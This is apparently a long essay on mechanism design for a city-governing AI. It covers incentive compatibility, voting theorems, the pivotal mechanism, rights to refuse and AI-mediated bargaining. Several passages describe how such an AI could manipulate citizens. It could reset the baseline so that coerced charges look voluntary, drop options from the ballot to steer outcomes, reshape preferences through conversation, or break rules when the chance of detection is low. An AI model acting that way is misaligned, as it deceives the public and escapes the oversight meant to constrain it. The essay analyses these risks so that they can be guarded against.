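- A *baseline* x₀, which a citizen keeps if she refuses to take part or if nobody decides anything. Here it might be free entry to the centre.
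- *Messages*, a set Mᵢ of things that citizen i may report, such as a vote, a ranking or a sum of money.
- A *rule* h, which turns every possible combination of messages into one outcome and a payment pᵢ from each citizen.

If outcome x is worth uᵢ(x, tᵢ) euros to citizen i, she ends up with uᵢ(x, tᵢ) − pᵢ. The messages and the rule together form the mechanism, and the AI runs it.

A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if each citizen does best by reporting honestly. In the strong version, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others report. In the weaker, Bayesian version, honesty only has to be best on average, given the citizen's beliefs about the others and assuming they are honest too.

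Rules that look fair often fail even the weaker version. In an example of Myerson's, a seller values an object at either 0 or 80 dollars and a buyer values it at either 100 or 20, each with even odds. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, recommends a sale at the price halfway between them. A seller who values the object at 0 and admits it gets 10 or 50 dollars, so 30 on average. If he claims 80, he loses the sale when the buyer's value is 20 but gets 90 dollars when it is 100, so 45 on average. He will therefore lie, and the mediator will miss some sales that both sides wanted.

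### The revelation principle

There are endless possible mechanisms, from referendums to auctions to week-long assemblies. Nobody could examine them all, but the *revelation principle* makes this unnecessary. It states that whatever citizens bring about in equilibrium under any mechanism, a mechanism that simply asks for their types, and gives them no reason to lie, can bring about as well. (In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only her own behaviour.)

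The proof is short. Suppose that in some mechanism's equilibrium a citizen of type tᵢ sends the message sᵢ(tᵢ), which may be a lie. Build a new mechanism that asks each citizen for her type, works out the message she would have sent, and applies the old rule:

h*(t₁, …, tₙ) = h(s₁(t₁), …, sₙ(tₙ))

If citizen i could gain by reporting a false type t′ᵢ in the new mechanism, she could have gained in the old one by sending sᵢ(t′ᵢ) instead of sᵢ(tᵢ). That is impossible, because the old strategies were an equilibrium. So honesty is an equilibrium of the new mechanism, and it leads to the same outcome and payments as before.

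Suppose the city compensates shopkeepers for lost trade, and they all claim 50% more than they lost. Under the new mechanism, they report their true losses and the AI adds the 50% itself, so they receive the same compensation as before.

The principle is most useful for proving that something can't be done. If no mechanism can reach a goal in an equilibrium where people report honestly, no app, market or assembly will reach it in equilibrium either. But the principle does not guarantee that people will settle on the honest equilibrium, because the same mechanism may have others. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) gives the example of voters who abandon a candidate because each expects the rest to do so.

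The proof also assumes that the designer keeps its word. Myerson explains the principle using a "trustworthy" mediator to whom each person reports in confidence. Under the new rule, the AI has the shopkeepers' true figures. If the shopkeepers expect it to misuse those figures, they will lie again, like the residents who were asked about their incomes.

Keeping answers confidential matters as much as good faith. Myerson fixes the sale described above by having the mediator cancel some worthwhile trades, just often enough that lying no longer pays. But if the seller learns that the buyer is eager before reporting his own value, he earns $50 by being honest and about $67 on average by lying. An AI could undo an otherwise sound mechanism by letting residents see each other's answers too early.

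### One strategic vote among three options

Most public decisions don't involve payments. People rank the options and a voting rule picks one. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, as stated in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021), covers rules that always pick a single winner from at least three options, where voters may hold any ranking and every option wins under some set of ballots. Under such a rule, honesty is a dominant strategy for every voter if and only if the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular voter's favourite always wins.

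Suppose nine councillors choose between a road charge, new bus lanes and doing nothing. The option ranked first by the most councillors wins, and a tie leaves things as they are. Four councillors rank doing nothing first and four rank bus lanes first. The ninth prefers the charge, then bus lanes, then doing nothing. If she votes honestly, bus lanes and doing nothing tie at four votes each, and she gets the result she likes least. If she pretends to prefer bus lanes, they win by five to four.

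A cleverer AI can't get round this, because the theorem holds for every rule that fits the description, however the AI computes the result. It is less clear whether this matters in a large city, where a voter must guess how the others will vote and a single ballot rarely decides anything. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) shows that, with three options, a randomly chosen voter who changes her ballot at random has a non-negligible chance of gaining, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or nearly always picks from the same two options. The chance for any one voter may still be small, but residents whose AI assistants forecast everyone's ballots would find opportunities to manipulate the vote more easily.

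Drawing lots helps only a little. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) explains that Gibbard proved in 1977 that if a randomised rule rewards honesty and never picks an option when everyone prefers another, it must choose a dictator by lottery. For example, the city could draw one of the nine councillors' ballots from a hat and enact her first choice. Everyone would then vote honestly, but the charge would have a one in nine chance of becoming law even if the other eight councillors preferred something else.

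### Restricting the question: the median rule

The theorem assumes that voters can hold any ranking. If they are only choosing a charge from 0 to 8 euros, their preferences may be more orderly. University of Texas at Arlington's *CSE 6319 Notes 3* (2022) define preferences over points on a line as *single-peaked* when each person has one favourite point and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side.

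Suppose five residents favour charges of 0, 2, 3, 5 and 8 euros. If the AI takes the average, the charge is 3.60, and the resident who wants 5 can raise it to 4.20 by claiming to want 8. If the AI takes the median, the middle value, the charge is 3, and claiming 8 would not change it. She can move the median only by naming a figure below 3, which would lower a charge she wants raised. The same reasoning applies to a resident who wants less than 3, so honesty is a dominant strategy for everyone.

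The rule depends on preferences that real residents may not have. Someone might prefer either a free road or an 8-euro charge that clears it to a 4-euro charge that leaves her stuck in traffic. Once the city must also decide on exemptions and how to spend the revenue, the options no longer lie on a line. The median also doesn't reflect how much each resident has at stake, so a nurse who would have to give up her job over a 3-euro charge has no more influence than a resident who hardly drives.

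### Using payments: the pivotal mechanism

Payments let people show how much they care. Suppose three citizens are deciding whether to build a park that costs 90, and they would split the cost equally. They value the park at 60, 35 and 5. After each pays 30, their net values are 30, 5 and −25. These add up to 10, so building the park does more good than harm when measured in money.

If the AI asked citizens how much they valued each option and added up the answers, everyone would exaggerate. The *pivotal mechanism*, which Edward Clarke proposed in 1971, stops this by charging each citizen for the loss her report causes the others. The AI works out what it would have decided without her report. She pays no tax if the decision would have been the same, and otherwise her tax equals the others' net loss from the change.

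Without the first citizen, the net values of 5 and −25 would add up to −20, and the city would not build the park. Her report changes the result and leaves the other two worse off by 20 in total, so she pays a tax of 20. Without the second citizen the total would be 5, and without the third it would be 35. The city would build the park in either case, so neither pays a tax.

| Citizen | Value of the park | Share of the cost | Net value | Tax | Final position |
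|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Second | 35 | 30 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Third | 5 | 30 | −25 | 0 | −25 |

No citizen can gain by lying on her own. The first citizen still comes out 10 ahead after her tax, so she has no reason to understate the park's value to her. To stop the park, the third citizen would have to claim a loss of at least 35, the others' combined gain. He would then owe a tax of 35 to avoid a loss of 25.

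The third citizen's position is troubling because he loses 25 and has no right to refuse, even though he told the truth and the mechanism worked as designed.

The tax can also leave the citizens worse off than if there were no park. The park produces a gain of 10 but the mechanism collects 20, so the three lose 10 in total unless the money comes back to them in some form. But returning the money gives them a reason to misreport their values. If they split it equally, the third citizen could claim a loss of 29 instead of 25. The city would still build the park, the first citizen's tax would rise to 24, and the third citizen's share of it would rise from 6.67 to 8.

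The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a related version in which each citizen's total bill is the cost of the park minus what the others say it is worth to them. The first would pay 50, the second would pay 25 and the third would receive 5. Each citizen, including the third, would end up 10 better off, but the city would raise only 70 towards a park that costs 90.

The pivotal mechanism also doesn't prevent collusion. If the second citizen claims a net value of 26 instead of 5, the decision about the park no longer depends on the first citizen's report, so she owes no tax. He owes none for his lie either, and she could give him half of what she saves.

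Finally, the method measures every gain and loss in money, and assumes that what people would pay doesn't depend on how rich they are. The third citizen may value the park at only 5 because 5 is all he can spare. An AI that added up willingness to pay would then be giving richer citizens more weight, even though nobody voted for that.

### Why nobody can read the people's will off their rankings

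An AI that could learn everyone's true ranking might avoid the problem of strategic voting, but it would still have to turn those rankings into a decision.

Suppose 100 residents rank the same three options. Forty rank doing nothing first, then bus lanes, then the charge. Thirty-five rank the charge first, then bus lanes, then doing nothing. Twenty-five rank bus lanes first, then the charge, then doing nothing. If the option with the most first places wins, the city does nothing. If there is a run-off between the top two options, the charge beats doing nothing by 60 to 40. If the AI compares the options in pairs, bus lanes win, beating doing nothing by 60 to 40 and the charge by 65 to 35. Each rule gives a different winner, even though the AI has the same perfect information in all three cases.

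Bus lanes beat both rivals head to head, so they may look like the obvious answer, but comparing pairs doesn't always produce a winner. Suppose one resident ranks the options charge, bus lanes, doing nothing; a second ranks them bus lanes, doing nothing, charge; and a third ranks them doing nothing, charge, bus lanes. The charge then beats bus lanes, bus lanes beat doing nothing, and doing nothing beats the charge, each by two to one.

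Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings removes the difficulty. Suppose there are at least three options, and the method must turn any set of citizens' rankings into a ranking for the city that has no cycles. If every citizen prefers one option to another, the city must too. The city's order of any two options may depend only on how citizens order those two, so that adding or dropping a third can't reverse it. Arrow showed that only a dictatorship meets all these conditions. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that a proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the result about strategic voting, translates directly into a proof of Arrow's.

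So someone must decide which condition to give up. A vote can't settle this, because ballots have no result until there is a rule for counting them. If the AI chooses, it decides whether the city gets a charge, bus lanes or neither, while appearing only to report what people want.

Arrow's theorem applies only to rankings. An AI that also knew how strongly each resident felt could avoid the theorem's conclusion by adding up gains and losses, but it would need an exchange rate between one person's gain and another's. Measuring gains in euros favours the rich. Counting the gap between each person's worst and best options equally treats someone who barely cares like someone whose job depends on the outcome. More data won't settle which method is fairer, so choosing an exchange rate is as political as choosing a voting rule.

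### The whole problem

With these pieces we can write down the task of a governing AI that accepts limits. By the revelation principle it is enough to consider mechanisms that ask for types. Let t stand for everyone's reports together, x(t) for the outcome and p(t) for the payments. The designer chooses x and p to

maximise E[W(x(t), p(t), t)],

where W is the agreed measure of welfare and E means the average over all the types that citizens might turn out to have. To keep the constraints short, let Uᵢ(r; tᵢ) be what citizen i expects to end up with if her type is tᵢ, she reports r, and everyone else is honest.

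| Constraint | In symbols | In words | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive compatibility | Uᵢ(tᵢ; tᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(r; tᵢ) for every r | No citizen expects to gain by lying | Averaging the charges that residents ask for |
| Participation | Uᵢ(tᵢ; tᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(x₀, tᵢ) | No citizen expects to do worse than her baseline | Making the third citizen pay for the park |
| Reserved rights | (x(t), p(t)) lies in R for every t | Some results are off the table whatever people report | A charge that keeps a poor resident from the hospital |
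| Checkability | q(d) ≥ q₀ for every departure d | If the AI departs from the rules, someone notices with at least an agreed probability | Weighing residents' written comments by steps that nobody can inspect |
| Obedience | V ≥ (1 − λ)B | The AI does at least as well by keeping the rules as by breaking them | Relying on a promise that the AI would gain by breaking |

Every constraint holds for every citizen and every type she might have. R is the set of results that respect the reserved rights.

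The participation constraint protects what a citizen expects before she knows the others' reports, so the actual result may still leave her worse off. A reserved right holds whatever citizens report. Both can conflict with efficiency, because a park that benefits the city as a whole may be impossible to build if everyone it hurts can refuse it.

In the obedience constraint, V is what the AI gets by keeping the rules, B is what it gets by breaking them and staying in power, and λ is the chance that a breach removes it from power. The constraint's form comes from Myerson's model of a ruler who could seize investors' property. In Myerson's numerical example, nobody invests under a ruler who can't be overthrown. The ruler does best by making himself vulnerable enough that an attempted seizure would bring him down about half the time, because investors then trust him and he can tax what they produce.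 If the country has richer natural resources, the ruler prefers to keep absolute power and do without investors.

The last two constraints work together because people can only punish a breach that someone has noticed. Making λ large also has a drawback. In Myerson's model, a false scandal may bring down the ruler, and likewise a city that could dismiss its AI overnight would sometimes dismiss an honest one.

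Because the limits are written as constraints, no gain in W can justify a breach. If W instead valued each resident's access to the hospital at a million euros, the AI would cut a resident off whenever doing so gained other people even slightly more than that. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which proposes a mechanism for public participation in governing AI agents, also treats its requirements as conditions that any well-formed mechanism must meet, not as goals to trade off against each other. One of them is that a proposal can pass only if it is safe.

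Even the best mechanism that meets the constraints may look wasteful afterwards. In Myerson's repaired sale, the mediator must cancel one in nine of the trades that both sides would have welcomed, because otherwise the seller would lie. An AI that cared about the traders would want to let a cancelled sale go through once it knew their values. But if it did, the next seller would expect the same treatment and lie.

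Someone has to supply W, x₀, R, q₀ and the list of outcomes X before the AI can start. If citizens choose these inputs, the AI is an operator, but if it picks W for itself, it is a ruler, even though the mathematics is the same. *What Government by Algorithm Might Look Like* (Tagiew, 2020) treats mechanism design as a search through possible contracts for those that best serve a set of preferences. It assumes those preferences are given, whether they come from a dictator, an elite or the people. That assumption is reasonable for a study of feasibility, but it means that an AI could solve its problem perfectly and still serve a dictator.

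### What the standard model leaves out

The model assumes that only citizens have private information, but a governing AI would often know more than they do, even about how a policy will affect them. If it offers every shopkeeper 500 euros to accept the road charge, they may infer that it expects them to lose more than that. Myerson analysed this *informed principal* problem in 1983 and showed that the designer loses nothing by proposing the same mechanism whatever it knows, and letting its knowledge affect the result only inside the mechanism. But the AI then becomes another participant with private information, so the list needs an incentive constraint for the AI's honesty too. Participation also becomes harder to judge, because a shopkeeper can't tell whether she will be worse off if that depends on a forecast only the AI has.

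The model also assumes a fixed list of outcomes, but an AI that drafts policy would help write that list. *Selection as Power* (2026) makes this criticism of classical mechanism design and argues for limiting an AI's authority to generate and narrow down options. Among the 100 residents above, bus lanes win when the AI compares all three options in pairs. If it leaves bus lanes off the list, the charge wins by 60 to 40, so the AI could steer the city's decision while reporting every ballot accurately.

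This formulation also assumes that each citizen's type exists before anyone asks about it. If a conversation with the AI changes what the nurse wants, incentive compatibility no longer has a clear meaning, because she may honestly report a preference that the conversation created. Her expected gain would also depend on whether the AI measures it by her preference before the conversation or after it. If the AI could choose between the two, it could satisfy every inequality in the table by persuading citizens to like the outcome they were going to get.

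### Ranking governments by how far people can change them

*Democracy as a Governance Algorithm*, published by Staunæs in March 2026, tries to formalise democratic limits in a different way. Its scheme is based partly on a resolution from a congress of AI "politicians" that Staunæs had convened at an art centre in Aarhus, and partly on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He treats any system of government as an algorithm D that takes in the state of the world and signals such as votes, protests and statistics, and produces laws, budgets and enforcement.

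Each algorithm gets three scores. *Habitability*, H(D), measures how well it preserves the systems that people's lives depend on, from the climate to schools and courts, over several decades. *Contestability*, C(D), measures how far the people it governs can understand its operations and interrupt or change them. *Extension*, E(D), measures how far it gives a voice to those it already tracks or acts on without recognising them. An algorithm that falls below a minimum level of habitability doesn't qualify as democratic. The rest are ranked by contestability, and extension only breaks ties. Mathematicians call this order *lexicographic* because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second.

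Staunæs rejects a weighted sum of the three scores because an optimiser would exploit the weak points of any single number, and whoever chose the weights would become a hidden sovereign. He makes habitability a floor, a minimum to meet rather than a goal to maximise, because a government that always preferred slightly more safety would give up all political freedom for it. The same reasoning suggests treating a reserved right as a floor. For example, a city must keep the hospital within every resident's reach, but an AI told to maximise access to it might close the roads to all other traffic.

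His scheme handles one of Pettit's worries better than the welfare problem does. Under his scheme, a benevolent system that carries out its designers' wishes flawlessly scores zero on contestability if nobody it governs can alter it. Under the welfare problem, the same system could score very well, and only the constraints would rule it out.

Under the lexicographic order, extension would almost never count, because scores measured on a fine scale almost never tie, and small errors in measuring contestability could change the winner. Staunæs recognizes the second problem and suggests treating scores within a certain margin of each other as equal. But margins can bring back the circles that can arise in majority voting. Suppose contestability scores within 0.05 of each other count as tied, and three algorithms score 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58 on contestability and 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on extension. The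 first ties with the second on contestability and beats it on extension, and the second beats the third in the same way. Yet the third beats the first on contestability, because their scores differ by 0.08.

The scheme may also produce no winner, or a poor one. *Democracy as a governance algorithm*, a version on the forum LessWrong, notes that the set of democratic algorithms is empty if none clears the floor, or if there is always a slightly better candidate. A winner may only be the best of several poor candidates, and Staunæs calls his scheme a diagnostic tool rather than a certificate of legitimacy. He answers the objection that Arrow's theorem defeats any such project by saying that he isn't aggregating preferences. He accepts that the conflict then shifts to how to measure the three scores, so someone still has to make the political choice.

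Because the definition leaves out preferences, it also leaves out incentives. It does not ensure that people will report honestly to the algorithm, or that the algorithm will do as it should when it could gain by doing otherwise. The scheme also has no participation constraint. Staunæs lists a right to exit as only one of the interventions that can raise the contestability score, along with appeals, audits and vetoes. An algorithm that offered enough of the others could therefore rank first without letting anyone refuse.

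## What does it cost to let citizens refuse?

A right to refuse seems like the simplest protection against a governing AI, because it lets a citizen turn down a bad deal. How well it protects her depends on what she is left with if she refuses. The right can also deprive a society's members of most of what they hoped to gain by acting together.

### Threats, offers and the baseline between them

In his 1969 essay *Coercion*, the philosopher Robert Nozick asked what separates a threat from an offer. Roughly, refusing a threat leaves you worse off than you would otherwise have been, while accepting an offer leaves you better off. The distinction therefore depends on what "otherwise" means. Nozick imagined a slave whose owner beats him every day and now proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared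 with what the slave is entitled to. Nozick thought the second comparison was the right one here because the slave himself would prefer it.

In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer tied the baseline more firmly to rights. On his account, a proposal coerces someone if it threatens to leave her with less than she has a right to and she has no reasonable alternative to giving in. So to tell whether a road charge is a threat or an offer, we must first decide whether drivers had a right to enter for free.

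In the participation constraint this baseline is x₀, and the constraint protects a citizen only if x₀ stays fixed. Suppose the AI wants 8 euros from every driver, and many would refuse because they now enter free. The AI first closes the centre to private cars, then offers entry for 8 euros. Drivers whose trips are worth more than 8 euros accept and gain. The rest stay out and are no worse off than under the closure. The constraint holds for every citizen, and the AI can report that everyone who paid did so voluntarily. If the AI could let the bus service deteriorate until people would pay far more to drive, it wouldn't need to close the roads.

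So a ruler who controls the baseline can make any demand look voluntary. The obvious remedy is to fix x₀ before the AI takes office and not let the AI change it, but a baseline written for today's traffic will fit badly in twenty years, and someone will have to revise it. A more generous fallback doesn't always help either. *Mechanism Design by a Politician* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2024) studies an agenda-setter who proposes a public good and a list of contributions. It finds that raising what people get if they reject the proposal can either raise or lower how much of the good he provides.

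### When a citizen may say no

When citizens can refuse matters as much as the baseline. *On the Legitimacy of Coercion for the Financing of Public Goods* (Bierbrauer, 2009) gives the example of a bridge that some people will cross often and others rarely. Before anyone knows which group she will be in, everyone may agree to a rule that makes all of them pay. Once they know, the people who rarely cross will refuse, unless the bridge benefits them too. A still stronger right would let a citizen refuse after seeing the final decision and her bill. Economists call participation at these three stages *ex ante*, *interim* and *ex post*, and the welfare problem uses the interim constraint.

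Bierbrauer asks which right people would choose at the ex ante stage, before they know how much they value the bridge. If a benevolent planner builds it, they would give up the interim right, which lets them refuse once they know, because each gains on average from a planner who can make everyone pay. They would keep the right if the planner is selfish. Without it, he would still build a bridge of the right size, but he would take the whole benefit. A right to refuse forces him to leave people an *information rent*, which is the gain someone keeps because the planner doesn't know how much she would have paid.

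We have assumed that the AI tries to carry out its mandate, so it seems benevolent, but citizens would have to choose without being able to see its motives. They would also have to consider who supplies it. In an extension of Bierbrauer's model, a regulator sells a firm the right to provide the public good and collect the payments, and the firm may then extract everything that citizens would have gained. A city that rented its AI from a company on similar terms would have good reason to keep the interim right to refuse. Also, no actual citizen has ever been at the ex ante stage. A man who never crosses the bridge may accept that he would have agreed before he knew his own habits, and still not be persuaded that he did agree.

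### Two neighbours and a parking space

The standard answer to how much the interim right costs comes from the smallest possible case, one seller and one buyer. Suppose a resident owns a parking space that her neighbour would like to rent. Giving it up costs her c and having it is worth v to him, both measured in hundreds of euros a month. Each number is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and each person knows only their own.

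Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no mechanism can meet four demands together when the possible values overlap and every value in each range can occur:

- honesty is an equilibrium;
- neither trader, knowing their own value, expects to lose by taking part;
- the trade happens whenever v exceeds c;
- no outside money comes in.

Suppose the AI wants honesty to be each person's best choice whatever the other reports. The neighbour must then pay a price that his own report can't change, so he pays c. For the same reason, the owner must receive v. Each of them gains v − c, which makes 2(v − c) in total, but the trade creates only v − c, so the AI has to supply the difference. This subsidy averages 1/6, which is the whole expected gain from trade, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no mechanism can meet the first three demands with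 a smaller average subsidy.

Without a subsidy some worthwhile trades must fail. In this example the first two demands are compatible with a balanced budget only if v exceeds c by at least 1/2 on average in the trades that take place. If every worthwhile trade went ahead, the average gap would be just 1/3. Suppose the AI permits a trade only when the gap is at least k. The average gap then rises to k + (1 − k)/3, which reaches 1/2 when k = 1/4. The best rule therefore allows the trade only when the space is worth at least 25 euros more to the neighbour than to the owner. It yields an expected gain of

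∫ d(1 − d) dd, from d = 1/4 to 1, = 9/64,

where d is the gap and 1 − d its density. That is about 84 per cent of the possible 1/6. The rule blocks seven in every sixteen worthwhile trades, but they are the ones that matter least.

Ordinary haggling can produce the same trades as the best rule. Suppose an owner and a neighbour each name a price and, if the neighbour's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In the equilibrium that matches the best rule, an owner whose cost is 30 euros asks for 45, and a neighbour who values the space at 50 offers about 42. They don't trade, though any price between 30 and 50 would have suited both. A fixed price does nearly as well, and nobody has to guess what the other person thinks. Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, calculate that a take-it-or-leave-it price of 1/2 secures a gain of 1/8, which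 is 75 per cent of the possible gain.

If the AI does pay a subsidy, the amount it could lose depends on when people may refuse. *The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade* (Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla, 2026) keeps the requirement that honesty be each trader's best choice whatever others report. If traders could also refuse after seeing the result, the AI could owe as much as 100 euros on a single parking space. If they could refuse only beforehand, knowing how much they valued the space, a better scheme would cap the loss at 25 euros, though the average loss would stay the same. If they committed before learning how much they valued it, efficient trade could sometimes go ahead without any deficit. The city would raise the subsidy from taxpayers, who can't refuse to pay it, so the coercion would shift from the two neighbours to the taxpayers.

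### Why refusal gets worse with numbers

A loss of 16 per cent may be worth accepting to avoid pushing people around, but letting citizens refuse can cause larger losses with public goods. The park in the earlier example costs 90 and is worth 60, 35 and 5 to three citizens. When they split the cost equally, the third citizen lost 25. If he can refuse, the AI could largely exempt him by billing people in proportion to the values they report. If all three are honest, they pay 54, 31.50 and 4.50, and everyone gains.

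But now citizens pay less if they report a lower value. The first citizen can report 50 instead of 60. The reports then total 90, which is still enough for the city to build the park, and she saves 4. The second citizen can report 25 instead of 35 and save 6.50. If both do this, each trusting the other to be honest, the reports total only 80 and the city doesn't build the park.

The temptation is much stronger in a large city. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) considered a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement, where each person's valuation of the outcome is private and independent of the others'. They proved that under mild conditions the chance of going ahead with a worthwhile project falls towards zero as the group grows, and that this can happen even when everybody knows the project is worthwhile.

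A simple case shows how. Suppose each resident values a park at 20 or 60 euros, with even odds, and the park costs 30 euros per resident. In a big city the average value will be very close to 40, so the park is plainly worth building. Write Q₂₀ and Q₆₀ for the chance of a park as it looks to a resident who reports 20 or 60. The AI can charge a resident who reports 20 at most 20Q₂₀, or she will refuse. It can charge one who reports 60 at most 60Q₆₀ − 40Q₂₀, or she will pretend to be the other kind. Together these payments cover the expected cost only if

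Q₆₀ ≥ (5/3) Q₂₀.

In other words, reporting the higher value has to make a park at least two thirds more likely. This is possible with three residents. If the city builds whenever at least two of them report 60, an honest report of 60 triples the chance of a park from a quarter to three quarters. With 100,000 residents, a single report changes the outcome in only about one in 400 cases under majority rule, and no other rule gives residents more influence on average. The inequality then limits the chance of a park to about one in 200.

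Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, reach a similar conclusion about reforms in general. People who would gain understate their gains, people who would lose exaggerate their losses, and in a large group no one expects her own report to matter, so either almost nothing changes or the bargaining becomes coercive. Their example is oil fields with several owners, who waste less if they run the field as one unit. Owners generally agreed that this was efficient, but more than a century after Americans first struck oil, as many as 60 per cent of the fields in Oklahoma and 80 per cent in Texas were still not fully unified.

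One assumption behind these results is that costs grow with the population. Hellwig (2003), in *Public-Good Provision with Many Participants*, shows that if the cost doesn't depend on how many people benefit, and the ideal amount is bounded, voluntary provision approaches the ideal as the population grows. If the whole park cost a fixed sum, a large enough city could pay for it with a few cents from each resident. The cost of a flood warning is similarly fixed, but a bus network costs more as it serves more people.

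The other assumption matters more for a governing AI. Lehrer and Neeman require the bargaining to be anonymous, so that the result depends on the mix of reports and not on who made them. Other economists had shown that if people's values are even slightly correlated, a designer who knows what each person believes about the others can use side bets to get everyone to report truthfully. Lehrer and Neeman thought that no designer would know this much, though an AI that has read everyone's messages might. But the same bets can take away people's entire information rent, so an AI that could overcome refusal this way could also leave each citizen exactly at her baseline and keep the rest.

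### Cheaper ways to refuse

One response is to ask for consent to a bundle of decisions instead of to each one. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that linking many similar decisions brings the result close to full efficiency. Each person may claim to feel strongly only as often as people normally do. If the neighbours negotiate over a hundred parking spaces, the owner therefore saves her strong claims for the spaces she would really miss. The method assumes many comparable and independent decisions, and an AI that knows how often people feel strongly. A resident who happens to have strong objections unusually often faces the same limit as one who exaggerates, and the method doesn't help with a one-off decision such as building a motorway. It also moves refusal back towards the ex ante stage, because citizens accept or reject the bundle as a whole.

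Another response is to choose a better baseline. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer found in 1987 that partners can divide a jointly owned asset efficiently, with no subsidy and no compulsion, if their shares are equal enough. If the two neighbours had owned the parking space together, any split from about 21–79 to 79–21 would have worked. A part-owner doesn't know whether she will end up buying or selling, so her reasons to overstate the asset's value and to understate it largely cancel out. A city could apply this by giving residents equal tradable rights to road space. Bierbrauer describes a related result by Hans Peter Grüner, in which public goods can be provided efficiently if citizens must do better than they would under a majority vote, rather than better than they would with no public good. That baseline would suit an AI whose proposals citizens could send back to the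 council, but it wouldn't protect anyone from the council. Both solutions assume that somebody fair sets the baseline, and the AI could pass off its 8-euro charge as voluntary because it had the power to set the baseline itself.

Knut Wicksell, a Swedish economist, suggested in 1896 that parliaments should approve spending, together with the taxes to pay for it, by a near-unanimous majority. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the idea its modern form in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They argued that requiring more people to agree limits what others can impose on you but makes decisions harder, so a society should choose the majority that minimizes these two burdens combined. This deals well with a lone holdout, but it assumes that the same people are not always outvoted. In Valvassori Bolgè's model, the agenda-setter needs only some of the votes and can choose whose, so an AI with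 the same power could win nine-tenths approval every month and put the burden on the same tenth each time.

The last resort is to leave. If a resident can move to another city, the AI can't take more from her than she would lose by moving. The protection is therefore weakest for people with sick parents, little savings or a job that exists nowhere else, and a self-interested ruler would take the most from them. Moving also helps only if other cities are governed differently, so it would offer no protection if one AI ran every city in the country.

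### What belongs to the citizen alone

Some choices seem too personal to bargain over. An AI should presumably let a resident decide what she reads at home. It should presumably also avoid an outcome when everyone prefers another. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that these two modest principles can conflict.

His example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, a prude and a lewd man. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose the lewd man to it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

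The prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, and that choice is his, so nobody reading it is better than the prude reading it. The lewd man would rather read it than have nobody read it, and that choice is his, so the lewd man reading it is better than nobody reading it. But both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man. Each outcome is therefore worse than one of the others under one of the principles.

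An AI told both to respect private choices and to satisfy everyone's preferences has the same problem. If unanimous preferences always take priority, it will press an unwilling man to read a novel and cite his own ranking as evidence. If private choices always take priority, as they do when the law makes them reserved rights, it must sometimes leave everyone with a result they like less than an available alternative. The AI could ignore preferences about other people's private lives, but it would then have to decide which preferences those are. For example, whether someone who objects to a neighbour's bonfire is meddling or protecting her own lungs depends on which way the smoke blows.

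The two men could also make a contract under which the prude reads the book and the lewd man doesn't. This gives them both what they prefer, and each uses his right by trading it. But the prude would still rather not read the book after agreeing to, so someone has to check what he reads in his own home.

### If bargaining cost almost nothing

Contracts of this kind are rare because they are too much trouble to arrange. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were free, a polluter and his neighbours could settle their quarrel privately, without needing a government to decide it. Seb Krier (2025), in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, proposes to get close to that world by giving every person an AI agent that negotiates according to her wishes. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*,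 expect AI agents to greatly reduce the costs of finding, negotiating and enforcing deals, and Obadia (2026) sets out a research programme on that basis for the British funding agency ARIA.

In one of Krier's examples, a family's child has asthma, so their agent quotes delivery trucks a high price for entering the street. The truck's agent pays the family and their neighbours, or takes another route. If a woman in labour needs to reach the hospital, the agents drop their prices at once. In another example, ten thousand residents form a coalition within moments and name a joint price for letting a factory pollute. This vision needs no single AI ruler, but the state still enforces contracts, protects basic rights and forbids what no one should be able to buy, such as the means to start a pandemic.

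AI agents could remove several obstacles to bargaining by finding everyone a decision affects, drafting terms for each person, collecting payments too small for a human to bother with, and holding the money until both sides have done their part. By Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning, if agreement took less time and effort, that would also justify requiring larger majorities.

Having AI agents negotiate for citizens would not remove private information. The traders in Myerson and Satterthwaite's model and the citizens in Mailath and Postlewaite's already negotiate for free, and deals still fail because people gain by hiding what they would accept. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) treats asymmetric information as a fundamental transaction cost. A faster agent doesn't lower that cost, and an agent loyal to its owner would hide her true price more skilfully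 than she could.

Krier has an answer to holdouts. If a developer wants to put up an ugly building, the homeowners form a club, each privately enters the least she would accept, and the software makes the developer a single offer. Krier thinks members gain nothing by overstating their minimum, since everyone receives the same clearing price, but the member whose number sets that price can gain. Suppose nine homeowners would accept 10,000 euros each and the tenth wants 30,000. If everyone must agree, the price is 30,000 each. If the tenth suspects that the developer would go to 40,000, she has reason to claim 40,000, and if that is too high, all ten lose a deal they would have accepted.

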